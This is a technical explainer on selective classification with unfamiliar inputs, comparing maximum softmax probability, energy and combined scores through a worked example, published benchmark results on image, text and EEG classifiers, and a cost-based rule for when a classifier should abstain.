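Selective classification measures how well a system abstains on inputs it would get wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs it gets wrong. Accepting an unfamiliar input also counts as an error, since no known class is correct.

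Suppose a system meets these six inputs:

| Input | Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, correct prediction | (9, 0, 0) | 0.9998 | 9.00 |
| B: familiar, correct prediction | (7, 0, 0) | 0.998 | 7.00 |
| C: familiar, wrong prediction | (8, 7.5, 0) | 0.622 | 8.47 |
| D: familiar, wrong prediction | (7, 6.8, 0) | 0.550 | 7.60 |
| E: unfamiliar | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5.02 |
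| F: unfamiliar | (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 4.04 |

Energy has an AUROC of 100% for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, while the MSP has 50%. The figures are reversed for separating correct from wrong predictions on familiar inputs.

If the system accepts two inputs, a coverage of 33%, the MSP selects A and B, for a selective risk of zero, and energy selects A and C, for a risk of 50%. If the system accepts four inputs, both scores have a risk of 50%, but the MSP accepts the two unfamiliar inputs and energy accepts the two wrong predictions. The better score then depends on which kind of error does more harm. Requiring both an MSP above 0.9 and a negative energy above 6 selects only A and B.

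### Evidence from image classifiers

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured both kinds of error on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of errors each score accepts, averaged over five training runs, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified familiar images.

| Score | Misclassified familiar images | OOD images |
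|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.13% | 43.25% |
| Energy | 69.79% | 35.32% |
| SIRC (MSP with feature residual) | 52.10% | 34.98% |

Energy accepts fewer OOD images than the MSP but many more misclassified ones. Ordinary OOD benchmarks hide this weakness because they count rejecting a misclassified familiar image as a false alarm. On wildlife photographs, energy was better than the MSP at ordinary OOD detection, but only because it gave higher scores to familiar images that the network misclassified. It was no better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones. This matches what Yang and colleagues found for the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD.

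SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, combines the MSP with a second score S that helps to detect unfamiliar inputs. In the version shown here, S is the negative length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. With the recommended settings, the combined score is

−(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−z − 3))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which S exceeds its average on familiar images. For a typical familiar image, z is about 0 and the factor on the right is 1.05, so the MSP determines the ranking. At z = −6 the factor is 21.1. An image with an MSP of 0.98 then scores about the same as a typical familiar image with an MSP of only 0.60. However, if the MSP is exactly 1, the combined score is zero, the highest possible, however unfamiliar the features are.

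*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested more kinds of failure, including blurred or noisy images and new subtypes of known classes. It compared the MSP with the maximum logit and several other scores, but not with energy. The table gives selective risk for convolutional networks, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

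| Test | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera photographs, familiar | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as new classes | 32.1% | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 53.3% | 54.4% |

No method in the study beat the softmax scores across the whole range of failures. The maximum logit did better mainly on new classes that were clearly different from the training classes, though not on all of them.

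Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can put the MSP at a disadvantage. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP is exactly 1 whether two logits differ by 18 or by 25, so it can't rank these inputs. On a vision transformer for CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Rounding may therefore explain part of the advantage that logit scores show in some comparisons.

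### The best rule when the costs are known

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) worked out when an ideal system should abstain. Let c_err be the penalty for accepting a wrong prediction on a familiar input, c_out the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar input, and c_in the penalty for rejecting a familiar one. These penalties also reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are.

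At an input x, accepting has an expected cost of c_err · r(x) · p_in(x) + c_out · p_out(x), where r(x) is the true chance that the prediction is wrong if x is familiar. Rejecting costs c_in · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the system should reject x if

c_err · r(x) + c_out · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

Suppose c_err is 0.6, c_out is 0.3 and c_in is 0.1:

| Input | r | p_out / p_in | Left side | Decision |
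|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | Accept |
| Ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.255 | Reject |
| Confident but probably unfamiliar | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.312 | Reject |
| Somewhat doubtful on both counts | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.105 | Reject |

In the last row, neither term exceeds 0.1, but their sum does. If unfamiliar inputs don't matter, c_out is zero and the rule reduces to a threshold on the MSP. Only the density ratio is left if wrong predictions on familiar inputs don't matter.

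The density of familiar inputs affects the rule only through this ratio. If energy has been fine-tuned with margins, the ratio can be calculated from the score, at least in an ideal network. The score determines p, the probability that an input came from the training data rather than the outliers, and the ratio is (1 − p)/p. For example, with margins of −23 and −5, a score of 19.4 gives a p of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.25. The conversion requires this fine-tuning and works for outliers like those used in training.

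Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive a rule of the same form for an operator who specifies how many familiar inputs the system must accept. They also prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee a nearly optimal rule from familiar data alone. The training data contain no information about p_out, so any second score computed only from those data relies on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

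The experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues show how much depends on this guess. They penalized accepting an OOD image three times as heavily as accepting a wrong prediction, and half the test images were OOD. The table gives the area under the curve of risk against the share of images rejected, averaged over five OOD sets for CIFAR-100 and eight for ImageNet. Lower values are better.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
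|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.344 | 0.233 |
| Energy | 0.319 | 0.241 |
| Additive rule with feature length | 0.254 | 0.273 |
| Additive rule with feature residual | 0.301 | 0.208 |
| SIRC with feature residual | 0.327 | 0.209 |

The additive rule does best on both datasets, but with a different second score on each. With feature length as the second score, it is the best method on CIFAR-100 but the worst on ImageNet. With the residual as the second score on ImageNet, replacing SIRC's formula with the theoretically correct one makes almost no difference.

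### Choosing a score by the failure expected

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested single scores and pairs of scores on mixtures of familiar and OOD images. The table gives selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. In the last column, the system accepts an image only if it passes separate thresholds for the MSP and energy.

| Familiar and OOD images | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MSP and energy |
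|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 20.3% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 36.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet, near | 24.1% | 30.3% | 35.6% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet, far | 9.8% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 9.8% |

On ImageNet, the maximum logit does worse than the MSP, and energy does worse than both. This fits the formula above, since the maximum logit doesn't depend on r and energy favors inputs with a larger r. The combination can't do worse than the MSP in this table, because the evaluation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage. In a fairer check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds on one OOD set and tested them on another. A pair of scores still did slightly better than either alone.

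The MSP is therefore the better default if most failures will be mistakes on familiar inputs. Energy is worth testing if most failures will come from plainly unfamiliar inputs, as in the CIFAR-100 results, but unfamiliar data alone does not make it a safe choice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested selective classification on four pairs of text datasets, each with a familiar dataset and a closely related OOD one, and energy hardly reduced the risk on any of them.

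If both kinds of failure matter, the second score should provide information that the MSP lacks. Bomatter and Gouk tested the MSP with such a score on original EEG recordings mixed with copies at double the sampling rate. They set both thresholds using only familiar data. The table gives coverage followed by accuracy on the accepted recordings.

| System | Originals only | Originals and altered copies |
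|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 100% / 80.5% | 100% / 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% / 83.8% | 89.2% / 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% / 80.8% | 49.5% / 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% / 84.1% | 43.7% / 84.1% |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) caught ordinary mistakes but accepted about 90% of the altered copies of the recordings, a slightly higher share than it accepted of the originals. SITN rejected nearly all the copies but hardly improved accuracy on the originals. With both methods combined, accuracy was 84.1% whether or not the altered copies were included.

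Energy is a weak choice for the second score to combine with the MSP on a network like the ImageNet transformer that Li, Sha and colleagues tested. Adding it lowered that transformer's average risk by less than 0.1 points, while adding the Mahalanobis distance to the MSP lowered it by 1.5 points on near images and 2.1 on far ones.
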